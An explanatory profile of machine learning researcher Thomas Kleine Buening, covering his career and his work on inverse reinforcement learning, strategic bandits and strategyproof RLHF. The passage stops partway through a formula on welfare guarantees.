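# Thomas Kleine Buening: research from inverse reinforcement learning to strategic human feedback

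## Career and the ideas behind the research

Thomas Kleine Buening is a machine learning researcher and postdoctoral fellow at ETH Zurich's AI Center. Kleine Buening works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a program (an "agent") to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. In textbook problems the reward is given, but Kleine Buening mostly studies cases where the program has to learn it from people, by observing what they do, what they click or which of two answers they prefer. Much of the work is about what to do when some people want to steer the program for their own ends. Since about 2025 the main application has been training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

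### Posts and collaborators

Kleine Buening earned degrees in mathematics and then began a doctorate at the University of Oslo in 2021. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* by Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) still listed Oslo as Kleine Buening's affiliation in November 2023. Dimitrakakis's group page, *Christos Dimitrakakis*, lists Kleine Buening as an Oslo PhD student working on "collaboration between humans and AI".

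Christos Dimitrakakis was also the first of three supervisors named in the University of Oslo's notice of the defence. The others were Anne-Marie George, a postdoc who works on computational social choice (the mathematics of combining many people's preferences), and Ingrid Chieh Yu, an associate professor in the informatics department. On 28 June 2024, Kleine Buening gave the trial lecture, a talk that candidates in Norway give as part of the examination, on "Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning". Of the three examiners, Debmalya Mandal of Warwick was later a co-author and Giorgia Ramponi of Zurich a mentor.

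The thesis, titled *Learning in the Presence of Cooperative, Adversarial and Strategic Agents* in the University of Oslo's list of 2024 defences (which spells his name Büning), collects five papers. The three adjectives sort people by what they want from the algorithm. Cooperative agents try to help it, adversarial agents try to corrupt its learning, and strategic agents don't want to do damage for its own sake but will game the algorithm if that benefits them. Most of Kleine Buening's later work concerns strategic agents.

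Kleine Buening next worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), lists this affiliation in March 2025. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported the paper through a partnership called FAIR. The University of Oxford's *Thomas Kleine Buening* page also lists Kleine Buening as an associate member of its computer science department, attached to FAIR.

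Kleine Buening moved to Zurich in 2025 and holds a postdoctoral fellowship at the ETH AI Center, with Andreas Krause of ETH and Giorgia Ramponi of the University of Zurich as mentors. According to the center, each fellow works with two principal investigators from different fields. Because of this joint mentorship, Kleine Buening also has a staff page at the University of Zurich, which lists the title "Postdoc" in the Autonomous Learning and Predictive Intelligence Lab. That appears to be the current position as of December 2026.

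Kleine Buening's co-authors changed as he moved between posts. His list, *Publications and Preprints*, includes seven papers from 2022 to 2024, six of them co-written with Dimitrakakis. George co-wrote the two from 2022, and Victor Villin, a doctoral student of Dimitrakakis at Neuchâtel, shared first authorship on one from 2024. Aadirupa Saha and Haifeng Xu co-wrote the papers on strategic behaviour in recommendation systems, and Kleine Buening visited Xu's group at the University of Chicago in December 2024. His new co-authors in Britain were Marta Kwiatkowska and Jiarui Gan, both of Oxford, and Mandal. In Zurich his co-authors include Krause, Ramponi, Jonas Hübotter and Barna Pásztor. Pásztor, a doctoral fellow under the same two mentors, had led the team that did the later training stages of Apertus, the Swiss open-source language model.

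### Rewards, and guessing them from behaviour

A commuter deciding how to get to work faces a simple reinforcement learning problem. The morning's weather and roadworks make up the *state*, taking the bus or the bicycle is an *action*, and the *reward* might be minus the number of minutes the trip takes. A *policy* is the commuter's rule for choosing, such as cycling when it is dry and taking the bus when it rains. Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and often a horizon H, the number of steps before the episode ends. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards over those H steps, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value. If the commuter would happily ride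 ten minutes longer to take the river path, then minutes are the wrong measure, and even a successful search will find the wrong policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning means "recovering the agent's objective function through observed demonstrations" (Zheng, 2023, *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For example, if a neighbour walks past the nearest bakery every Saturday to reach another one three streets away, a natural guess is that the neighbour likes the second bakery's bread enough to make up for the extra walk.

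But many rewards could explain the same walk. The neighbour may care about the bread, the exercise, or somebody behind the counter. Mathematically, even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every choice equally good. Watching the same walk on more Saturdays will not show which reward is the right one. Seeing what the neighbour does when the far bakery is closed would help, and the Oslo papers on this subject develop that idea by having the learner act, or change the surroundings, so that people's behaviour reveals more.

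The guess also depends on what we assume about how people act on their wants. If the neighbour has never noticed the nearer shop, the walk tells us little about bread. Schultheis (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, points out that existing methods commonly assume full knowledge of the environment. They also assume that the person's policy stays fixed over time, although real people learn and change their habits. Such errors matter more for some methods than for others. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a mathematical framework for working out which wrong assumptions each standard model of behaviour can tolerate.

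### Learning by trying

Someone new to a neighbourhood has three places to go for lunch and does not know which is best. Every visit to an unfamiliar place gives them information but risks a bad meal. This is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Researchers call the options "arms".

The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If μ(i) is the average reward of arm i and μ* is the highest of these averages, regret after T rounds is the sum of μ* − μ(i) over the arms chosen in each round. Suppose the three places give average enjoyment of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A newcomer who tries the second and third twice each, then always chooses the first, has a regret of 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0.

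Theorists study how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Linear growth means the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round and never really learns. A common benchmark for good performance is growth like √(KT), where K is the number of arms. With ten arms, and ignoring constants, regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 100,000 rounds, so the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. One standard way to achieve this is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for each arm and picks the arm whose range has the highest upper end. A restaurant where the learner has had only one mediocre lunch still has a wide range, so it gets another chance, and each further visit narrows the range.

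Two variants of the bandit problem matter for Kleine Buening's work. In a *contextual* bandit, the best arm depends on circumstances the learner sees before choosing, such as the weather or which user is asking. This is a Markov decision process with a horizon of one step. In a *dueling* bandit, the learner picks two arms and finds out only which one won, with no scores. Training on human comparisons has much the same form.

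### Participants with interests of their own

In an ordinary bandit problem, the arms are passive. When the arms are restaurants in a recommendation system, however, their owners can rewrite menu descriptions to attract more customers, and they will adapt to whatever rule the system uses. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants behave as the designer wishes.

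Three people share an office and want it at 19, 21 and 24 degrees. If the thermostat is set to the average of their requests, honest requests give 21.3, but the third person can raise that to 23.3 by asking for 30. If it is set to the median, honest requests give 21, and asking for 30 changes nothing. The third person can only move the median by asking for less than 21, which would make the room colder. As long as each person is less happy the further the temperature is from their favourite, nobody can gain by lying under the median rule. A procedure with this property is *strategyproof*. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median from social choice theory for this reason, although the guarantee no longer holds automatically when preferences have many dimensions and estimates are imperfect.

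The median ignores how strongly people feel, so a colleague who falls ill at 21 degrees counts no more than one who barely notices the temperature. Auctions often account for strength of feeling by making bidders pay, which keeps them honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues' work on clickbait and the later work on human feedback don't use payments, so the choice of algorithm is the only source of incentives.

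Economists predict what people will do under a given set of rules by looking for an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no participant can gain by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. At a concert where the whole audience is standing, anyone who sits down alone sees only backs, so everyone keeps standing, even though they would all see just as well if they all sat. A game can have several Nash equilibria, some much worse than others, so anyone proving a guarantee about an algorithm has to specify whether it covers all of them or only the best.

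In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits first, and the follower responds after seeing the commitment. For example, when one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, the cutter divides it evenly because the chooser will take the bigger piece. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in Markov games* (Könönen, 2004) covered both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria for learning agents. Kleine Buening's clickbait model combines the two. The platform is the leader because it commits to a learning algorithm that every vendor knows. The vendors then choose how enticing to make their descriptions and reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

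### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model is a policy in the sense above. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. *Foundations of machine learning* (Kasy, 2027), a set of teaching slides from Oxford, illustrates the training stages with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute first trained the model to predict text, using 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and papers, then smaller amounts of specialised material. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good responses to prompts. It was then trained on preferences, given as pairs of responses with one marked as better. The last stage rewarded it for solving tasks with checkable answers.

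Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to do the preference stage. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person, the *labeler*, picks the better one. Developers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the model to produce responses with high reward.

The link between choices and rewards is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), the labeler prefers A with probability

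exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose the prompt asks for a birthday message and the labeler sees two drafts. If the drafts have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better draft a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting a reward reverses this calculation. If one draft wins 88 of 100 comparisons, the most likely difference is about 2. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine absolute quality.

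The formula also limits which preferences it can describe. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the reward differences add up, so A must beat C 88% of the time. No assignment of rewards can represent a group that on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Given a reward function, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without it, the model could learn to produce odd text that the fitted reward overrates. Direct preference optimisation, the method in the Olmo 3 pipeline, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but still uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

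The description so far assumes a single labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for k labelers, each with a separate reward function, and define a labeler's utility as the expected reward of the final policy under that labeler's reward function. *Social welfare* is the average of the k utilities. If a policy gives three labelers utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its social welfare is 0.6. Its suboptimality is the difference between the highest achievable social welfare and its own.

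When several labelers train a model, each might get a model they like better by exaggerating their preferences. A training method is strategyproof if answering according to their true reward function gives a labeler at least as much expected utility as answering according to any false one, whatever the other labelers report. ε-strategyproofness is a weaker condition that allows a labeler to gain at most ε by misreporting.

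## University of Oslo, to 2023: learning goals from behaviour and discouraging clickbait

Kleine Buening's research in Oslo began with programs that work with people who want to help. In these papers, the program has to infer the person's goal from their behaviour. By 2023 Kleine Buening had moved on to studying online sellers, who gain by misleading the program.

### Learning a partner's goal by moving first

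Imagine a person trying to reach a room in a building full of locked doors, while a program controls the locks. Both earn the same reward when the person gets there, but only the person knows which room it is. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, asked how the program should act in such a case. In each episode, the program first commits to a policy for opening doors. The person sees the policy and chooses a route. The program watches, updates its guess about the reward and commits to a new policy. This is a Stackelberg game in which leader and follower want the same thing. (Kleine Buening returned to leader-follower games in 2025, with Stackelberg learning from human feedback.)

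Moving first lets the program choose what evidence it will get. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is P(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the program's action and b is the person's. Once the program has fixed its policy, the person can average over a and plan as if alone, so each policy gives the person a different environment to plan in. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) had already modelled a human and a robot who share a reward that only the human can see, and studied how the human should demonstrate a task to the robot. Kleine Büning and colleagues assume no control over the human, so the program has to seek out the information itself.

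Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water. Offering all three shows only that tea comes first. Offering a gamble and changing its odds can also show how strong the preferences are. Let water be worth 0 and tea 1. If the person chooses a guaranteed coffee over a machine that gives tea half the time and water the other half, coffee is worth at least 0.5. If they switch to the machine once its chance of giving tea rises to 70%, coffee is worth at most 0.7.

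The values 0 and 1 in this example are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which behaviour is best. Mathematicians call these changes positive affine transformations. A helper can't distinguish a reward from its transformed versions by watching behaviour, but it doesn't need to, because the same plan is best under all of them.

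The main theorem assumes that the partner always responds optimally and that the program can create any transition probabilities. There is then always some policy of the program for which the partner's response fits only the true reward and its positive affine transformations, so one episode can be enough to identify the reward up to those transformations. The right policy depends on the reward, which the program doesn't know, but the program can guess the reward and check in a single episode whether the guess is correct. The authors call the assumption about transition probabilities very strong, and a program that only opens doors is far from meeting it.

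Their algorithm uses each response to rule out the rewards under which the partner would have done better to act differently. The remaining rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so linear programming, a standard method, can find one. The algorithm picks one using a random criterion, works out the best joint plan for it and commits to its own half of the plan. If the partner's response is inconsistent with that reward, the algorithm adds the new inequalities and tries again. Its average regret per episode falls to zero, provided that whenever a wrong guess leads to a bad plan, the partner's response can expose the mistake. Without that condition, the algorithm could settle on a bad plan and never detect the mistake.

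People also make mistakes, so the authors model the partner as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward after taking it. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The partner acts at random when β = 0 and comes closer to perfect play as β grows. The program estimates β and the reward together. Planning also gets harder because the best policy to commit to can depend on where the episode starts, and the usual planning methods rely on one policy being best from every state.

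In the main experiment, the program and a simulated partner move a cart around a 7 × 7 grid. At each step, the program unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the partner chooses a direction. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, disappear once collected. After a few episodes, the program lost much less reward per episode than a standard method that had only seen the partner respond to one random policy. In a second test, the partner made occasional mistakes, and the standard method kept seeing new routes through a single maze. That method improved, but much less than the program, which varied the maze. Randomly generated problems with 200 states gave similar results. The problems were small, though, and the simulated partners behaved exactly as the model assumed.

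### Choosing where to watch

In the next paper on this theme, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the program chooses a setting and watches an expert work in it, but no longer takes part in the task itself. The first version dates from 2022, and Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) presented the final one as a talk at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Their example is a maze with three goal squares and some lava to avoid. An expert who wants to reach a goal quickly always walks to the nearest one, so the learner gets no evidence that the other two exist, however many demonstrations it watches. If someone then blocks the route to the nearest goal, the learned reward can't guide a robot to another. Moving an obstacle before the next demonstration is an easy fix. Since an expert's time is expensive, the learner gets only a fixed number of rounds and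 has to choose its mazes well.

The learner chooses by asking where its current knowledge would serve it worst. It holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible reward function. For an environment T and a policy π, the *Bayesian regret* is the average, over that belief, of the value of the best policy for the reward in question minus the value of π. The learner then picks the environment that solves

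max over T of min over π of BR(T, π).

Suppose the learner thinks a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in the north room or the south room. In a maze where one corridor passes through both rooms, a single route collects the prize either way, so the regret is 0. In a maze where the expert must choose one room, any route collects 0.5 on average, while someone who knew the prize's location would collect 1. The regret is 0.5, so the learner shows the expert this second maze. A maze that nobody can solve has zero regret, because even someone who knew the prize's location could not collect it, so the learner avoids it. If the regret is zero in every available environment, the learner's average reward estimate already leads to optimal behaviour in all of them.

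For small problems, Kleine Buening and his co-authors combined this rule with Bayesian inference. After seeing two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. It did not find all the goals when it watched the expert in one fixed maze or in randomly generated ones, some of which were unsolvable and gave no information.

For larger problems they developed ED-AIRL, which replaces the full belief with a few separate reward estimates, one from each environment seen so far. They tested it on a maze with continuous movement and on three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer) with altered bodies and gravity. They gave each method 50 demonstrations. For the methods that infer a reward, they then trained a new policy on the learned reward and ran it in ten environments from which the learner had no demonstrations. In the table, a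 random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL (chosen environments) | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Same inference, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Standard method, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions directly | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from several environments helped with Hopper and HalfCheetah, but choosing them carefully did no better than choosing them at random. Careful choice did better in the maze and with Swimmer, but the results varied so much between runs that these test scores are only weak evidence of an advantage. Swimmer was unusual because copying the expert's actions beat every method that tried to learn a reward. The computation ED-AIRL needs also grows with the square of the number of rounds, because the learner trains many policies to choose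 each new environment.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with Dimitrakakis and three others as joint first authors, is related work on robust learning, which seeks a policy that performs well in the worst case rather than an informative environment. *Publications and Preprints* also lists *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, which won a best student paper award at the EAAMO conference in 2022.

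### Preferences that change

A separate project with Aadirupa Saha dealt with dueling bandits, which learn from pairwise comparisons. In *ANACONDA*, Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) let preferences change over time, as when a Christmas film wins in December and loses in July. They assume that at every moment some option beats each of the others more than half the time, and they measure regret against this current best option. Earlier methods required advance knowledge of how often preferences would change, and counted every change, even one between two films that nobody would pick first. ANACONDA drops options that keep losing but brings them back at random times, in case one of them has become the best. Its regret is of order K√(ST), up to logarithmic factors, for K options over T rounds, where S is the number of times the best option changes and need not be known in advance. No method can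 improve the dependence on S and T, though the dependence on K may be higher than necessary.

### Why a platform that ignores incentives keeps losing

In 2023, still in Oslo, Kleine Buening began to study bandit problems in which the options benefit from being chosen, unlike the options in a dueling bandit. A version of the clickbait paper appeared at an ICML workshop that summer, and the full paper followed at ICLR in 2024.

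The *strategic click-bandit* model has K sellers on a platform. Seller i's item has a true value μ(i) between 0 and 1, the average satisfaction of users who click on it. The seller cannot change this value, but can make the item's description more or less enticing to choose its click rate s(i), the probability that a user who sees the item clicks on it. The platform first announces its algorithm, and then each seller fixes a click rate for all T rounds. In each round, the platform recommends one item. The item's seller gains 1, and the platform observes the user's satisfaction, only if the user clicks. The platform initially knows neither the click rates nor the values.

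Sellers want as many clicks as possible. The platform also likes clicks, but not on items that disappoint. One way to express this is

u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)²,

where λ sets how much the platform dislikes a mismatch between the click rate and the true value. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives μ − 2λ(s − μ) = 0, so the platform's ideal click rate is s* = μ(1 + 1/(2λ)). With λ = 5 and μ = 0.8, that is 0.88. The description may oversell the item slightly, since clicks are useful too. At this rate the platform earns 0.88 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.08² = 0.672 per recommendation. If the seller pushes the click rate to 1, the platform earns 0.8 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.6.

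The loss is therefore 0.072 per round by Kleine Buening and colleagues' own formula. Both the preprint and the published version give it as at least 0.1, but their argument only requires the loss to be positive.

Even if the platform knew every item's true value and always recommended the best one, its regret would be linear in T. The seller of the best item would be recommended whatever the description looked like, and so would set the click rate to 1. The platform would then lose 0.072 in every round, or 3,600 over 50,000 rounds.

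A platform that also knew the click rates could recommend whichever item gives it the highest u, so the best seller would have to stay ahead of the runner-up. If the runner-up's item has a true value of 0.7, the most the platform can get from it is 0.5145. The best seller can still push the click rate to 1 and win, because that gives the platform 0.6. Closer competition helps the platform by limiting the click rate. Against a runner-up with a value of 0.78, who can offer the platform about 0.639, the best seller has to stop at a click rate of about 0.96. The platform still loses about 0.033 per round, so its regret is still linear. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that regret is linear in every Nash equilibrium, provided that one item is strictly the best and a click rate of 1 is worse for the platform than some lower rate.

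### Screening out exaggeration

Their remedy is an algorithm called UCB-S ("upper confidence bound with screening"). It chooses items by the ordinary UCB rule, applied to their true values, and also keeps a range of plausible click rates and a range of plausible values for each seller's item. After n recommendations and m clicks, the click-rate range extends √(2 log T / n) either side of the observed average, and the value range extends √(2 log T / m). After each recommendation, the algorithm works out the ideal click rate for every plausible value of the item. If the whole click-rate range lies above or below all of those ideals, it stops recommending the seller. If it has ruled out every seller, it recommends all of them at random for the remaining rounds.

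The seller with μ = 0.8 is again the example, with T = 50,000 and the observed averages assumed to match the true ones. If the seller sets the click rate to 1, the algorithm confirms the exaggeration after about 6,600 recommendations. The seller, who could have been recommended throughout, then loses all later clicks. If the seller instead sets the click rate to 0.9, just above the ideal 0.88, confirming the exaggeration would take about 250,000 recommendations, five times the number of rounds. A seller who keeps to the ideal rate avoids elimination with probability at least 1 − 1/T².

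So sellers will exaggerate, but only within the limits of the platform's uncertainty. The best seller can expect at least about T/K recommendations, which reduce the platform's uncertainty about the click rate to order √(K/T). The best seller's exaggeration is no larger than that, up to logarithmic factors, so over T rounds the platform loses at most about T × √(K/T) = √(KT) from it. Sellers with worse items get fewer recommendations, so the platform knows less about them and they can exaggerate more. In equilibrium, their exaggeration is at most on the order of the gap between their item's value and the best item's. This does little harm because the platform seldom recommends them.

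Adding up these losses gives regret of order √(KT log T) in every Nash equilibrium among the sellers. The paper also proves that any mechanism with an equilibrium must have regret of order √(KT) in some cases, even in its best equilibrium. Regret of that order is unavoidable even in an ordinary bandit problem, so strategic sellers add surprisingly little.

In an equilibrium, sellers have already worked out their best responses, but in the simulations they learn by trial and error. Four sellers, whose items had true values of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675, each started with a click rate of 1. After each of 20 epochs of 50,000 rounds, they adjusted their click rates in whichever direction would bring more clicks. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed close to 1. Under UCB-S, the seller with the best item moved close to its ideal rate of 0.825. The others stayed above their ideal rates, and the gap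 was larger for worse items.

UCB-S did worse than ordinary UCB at first. The sellers exaggerated so much that the algorithm eliminated them and fell back on random recommendations. Once they had adapted, its regret was much lower. A real platform that introduced such a rule might go through the same period, during which its users would get bad recommendations. The model also leaves out sellers who change their descriptions over time, for example by behaving well at first and exaggerating later. The authors left open whether UCB-S would still work against them. They also asked whether some mechanism could make a good strategy the best one for each seller whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy.

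### Later work on strategic options

*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) achieves dominant strategies in a different model. Each option receives a reward in private and can keep part of it, like an online shop that hides a sale from the advertiser who is owed a share, but no option can report more than it received. The learner drops options that report low rewards and pays bonuses at the end, which makes honest reporting best for each option whatever the others do. The learner is guaranteed to earn only about what the second-best option is worth, because the best one would otherwise need to report only slightly more than that to be chosen. Whether dominant strategies can be achieved in the click-bandit, which has no payments, remains open.

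Other follow-up work studies sellers who misreport what they are offering, such as a restaurant that lists itself under every cuisine a user could search for. Kleine Buening extended his work to this problem in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) at the Turing Institute, where he also moved from studying sellers to studying the people who train language models. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *COBRA*, consider that extension impractical when the platform doesn't know how features translate into rewards and has no outside baseline. (This is Indrajit Saha, not Aadirupa Saha.) Their algorithm uses the other sellers' data to predict cautiously what a seller's items should earn if the descriptions are true, then compares this with what they did earn. If all sellers are honest, none can gain much by misreporting, and the regret grows with √T in every equilibrium.

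Li and Zhong (2026), in *MESHA*, apply the threat of elimination to a different goal, finding the single best option within a fixed number of trials. In their example, a company with a fixed number of interviews wants to hire the best of several applicants, who may embellish their profiles. Efficient methods usually use the profiles to decide whom to interview, but Li and Zhong prove that weaker applicants can coordinate false profiles so that such a method never interviews the best one. MESHA interviews all remaining applicants equally often and eliminates those whose performance falls too far short of their claims. In any equilibrium, the probability of picking someone clearly worse than the best falls exponentially with the number of interviews. Li and Zhong also argue that the guarantees of both COBRA and Kleine Buening's extension rest on stringent assumptions. For instance, COBRA's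 test relies on data from the other sellers and can fail when several of them misreport at once.

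## Alan Turing Institute, 2024–2025: learning from people who misreport

At the Turing Institute, Kleine Buening wrote one paper about sellers who misdescribe their goods and another about labelers who misstate their preferences to influence how a language model behaves.

### Sellers who misdescribe what they offer

In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, a platform serves one user in each of T rounds. Each of K sellers reports d numbers, called features, that describe how its item suits that user, such as a restaurant's distance or how spicy its food is. Each seller wants as many recommendations as possible and can report false features. The user's expected satisfaction, called the expected reward, is a weighted sum of the true features, so false reports don't change it.

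A platform that treats the reports as true and picks the best-looking item has linear regret in every Nash equilibrium, unless the problem is so easy that even choosing at random would avoid linear regret. This holds even if the platform knows the weights. The sellers all make themselves look equally good, so the platform can't use the reports to tell them apart.

The remedy is to compare what sellers promise with what users get. If the platform knows the weights, it can convert each report into a promised reward. It drops a seller for good if, after n recommendations, the total promised reward exceeds the total actual reward by more than 2√(n log T), an allowance for bad luck. Game theorists call such a permanent punishment a grim trigger. With T = 10,000 rounds, the platform would catch a seller who promises 0.9 and delivers 0.6 after about 410 recommendations, but it would miss one who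 exaggerates by 0.05. UCB-S also misses small exaggerations.

If the platform doesn't know the weights, false features also distort its estimates of them. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism avoids this problem because it doesn't need the true weights. It only checks whether a seller's reports are consistent with the rewards that followed, by comparing a pessimistic estimate of what the seller promised with an optimistic estimate of what users received. If all sellers are honest, its regret is of order d√(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and no seller can gain more than about that many recommendations by lying. Under every Nash equilibrium, regret is at most of order dK²√(KT), which is a 100 times weaker guarantee with ten sellers. Kleine Buening and his coauthors conjecture that no algorithm can make complete honesty an equilibrium and keep regret low.

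A grim trigger works because rewards eventually reveal a false report. But no later observation will show that a labeler lied about preferring one answer to another, so the second paper needed a different approach.

### How a labeler gains by lying

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider k labelers who each compare n pairs of responses before training begins. A labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d features of the response, and only the labeler knows the weights. A labeler lies by picking false weights and answering every comparison as if those weights were real.

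Suppose the features are humour and detail. Labeler 1 cares only about humour, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about detail, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). The training method estimates both labelers' weights and picks the answer with the higher total score under those weights.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
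| Labeler 2, honest (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, lying (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if labeler 1 lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Labeler 1 prefers b, but honest reports lead to a. By pretending to dislike detail, labeler 1 switches the outcome to b and gains 0.25. Labeler 2 loses 0.5, so the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect minorities by maximising the utility of the worst-off labeler. If labeler 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2), honest reports again lead to a, which gives both labelers 0.5. When labeler 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to give labeler 1 a utility of 0, so the method chooses b.

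One liar can also do much more damage. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Answer a is almost perfectly accurate and has no humour. Answer b has a humour score of 0.01 and is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about emoji, b narrowly wins. The liar's utility rises by 0.01, while total utility falls from about 1 to 0.01.

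The preprint's proof of this result adds up the labelers' utilities, although the paper defines social welfare as their average. By that definition, welfare falls from about 0.09 to 0.001. Nearly all of it is still lost, but the absolute loss is eleven times smaller than with the sum. The difference matters for large groups because, if the reported weights are bounded, one labeler among k can lower the average only by an amount of order 1/k, so a single liar can ruin the outcome only when the others have little at stake.

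### What strategyproofness can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can remove the incentive to lie without losing welfare. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. The theorem covers voting rules that always name one winner and under which at least three candidates can win. If no voter can ever gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

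To apply the theorem, the paper gives each possible response its own feature, so that a labeler's weights can express any ranking. The labeler's favourite gets weight 1, the runner-up gets 1 − δ for a tiny δ, and the rest get almost 0. A strategyproof training method is then also a strategyproof voting rule, so one labeler must be a dictator. If there are ten labelers, and the dictator ranks a first and b second while everyone else ranks b first and a last, the method picks a. The total utility is about 1, when b would have given almost 10. A method that only chooses between two responses avoids dictatorship, but it does even worse when everyone's favourite is a third.

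Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ten friends each have a different favourite film that the others can't stand, but all share a close second choice. Drawing a name and playing that person's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. But if each person's enjoyment is scored from 0 to 1, the total is about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10. The paper uses a later theorem by Gibbard to extend its bound to methods that involve chance.

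### Taking the median

These results apply when labelers can have any ranking. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes restricting preferences as a standard way around such impossibility theorems, with the median as the voting rule. The median rule for the office thermostat relied on such a restriction.

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead restrict what the model can do. They assume that the average feature levels a policy can achieve form a box, or hyperrectangle, so the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each feature's combined weight, because it maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one.

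Suppose three labelers give humour weights of 1, 2 and −1. The mean is 0.67 and the median is 1, so using either would reward humour. If the third labeler reports −10 instead, the mean falls to −2.33 and a model trained on it becomes as humourless as possible. The median is still 1. The third labeler could change it only by reporting a weight above 1, which wouldn't make the model less funny.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the weights from comparisons. Its name, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, refers to maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make the observed choices most probable. It has four steps:

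1. For each labeler separately, find the maximum likelihood estimate under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region of plausible weights, with a radius of order √(d/n).
3. Pick one plausible set of weights per labeler and take the median for each feature. All the possible picks together give a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and return the policy with the best score.

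If the plausible medians for humour range from 0.5 to 1.5, the algorithm makes the model as funny as possible. If they range from −0.2 to 1.2, either more or less humour could do harm, so the algorithm chooses a neutral level.

If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, no labeler could gain by lying, whatever the others did. But it only estimates them, so a labeler who likes humour slightly might exaggerate to avoid being estimated as disliking it. A labeler can provably gain at most an amount of order κ√(d/n) by misreporting. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons makes this limit ten times smaller. The factor κ is large when a labeler's comparisons give little information about some of the features, for example because the two answers were always equally funny. Theories of learning from fixed data usually require good coverage of only the best policy. Here the data must cover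 all policies, because a false report could lead to any of them.

### How far the guarantees reach

For social welfare, the authors prove that the algorithm's suboptimality is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

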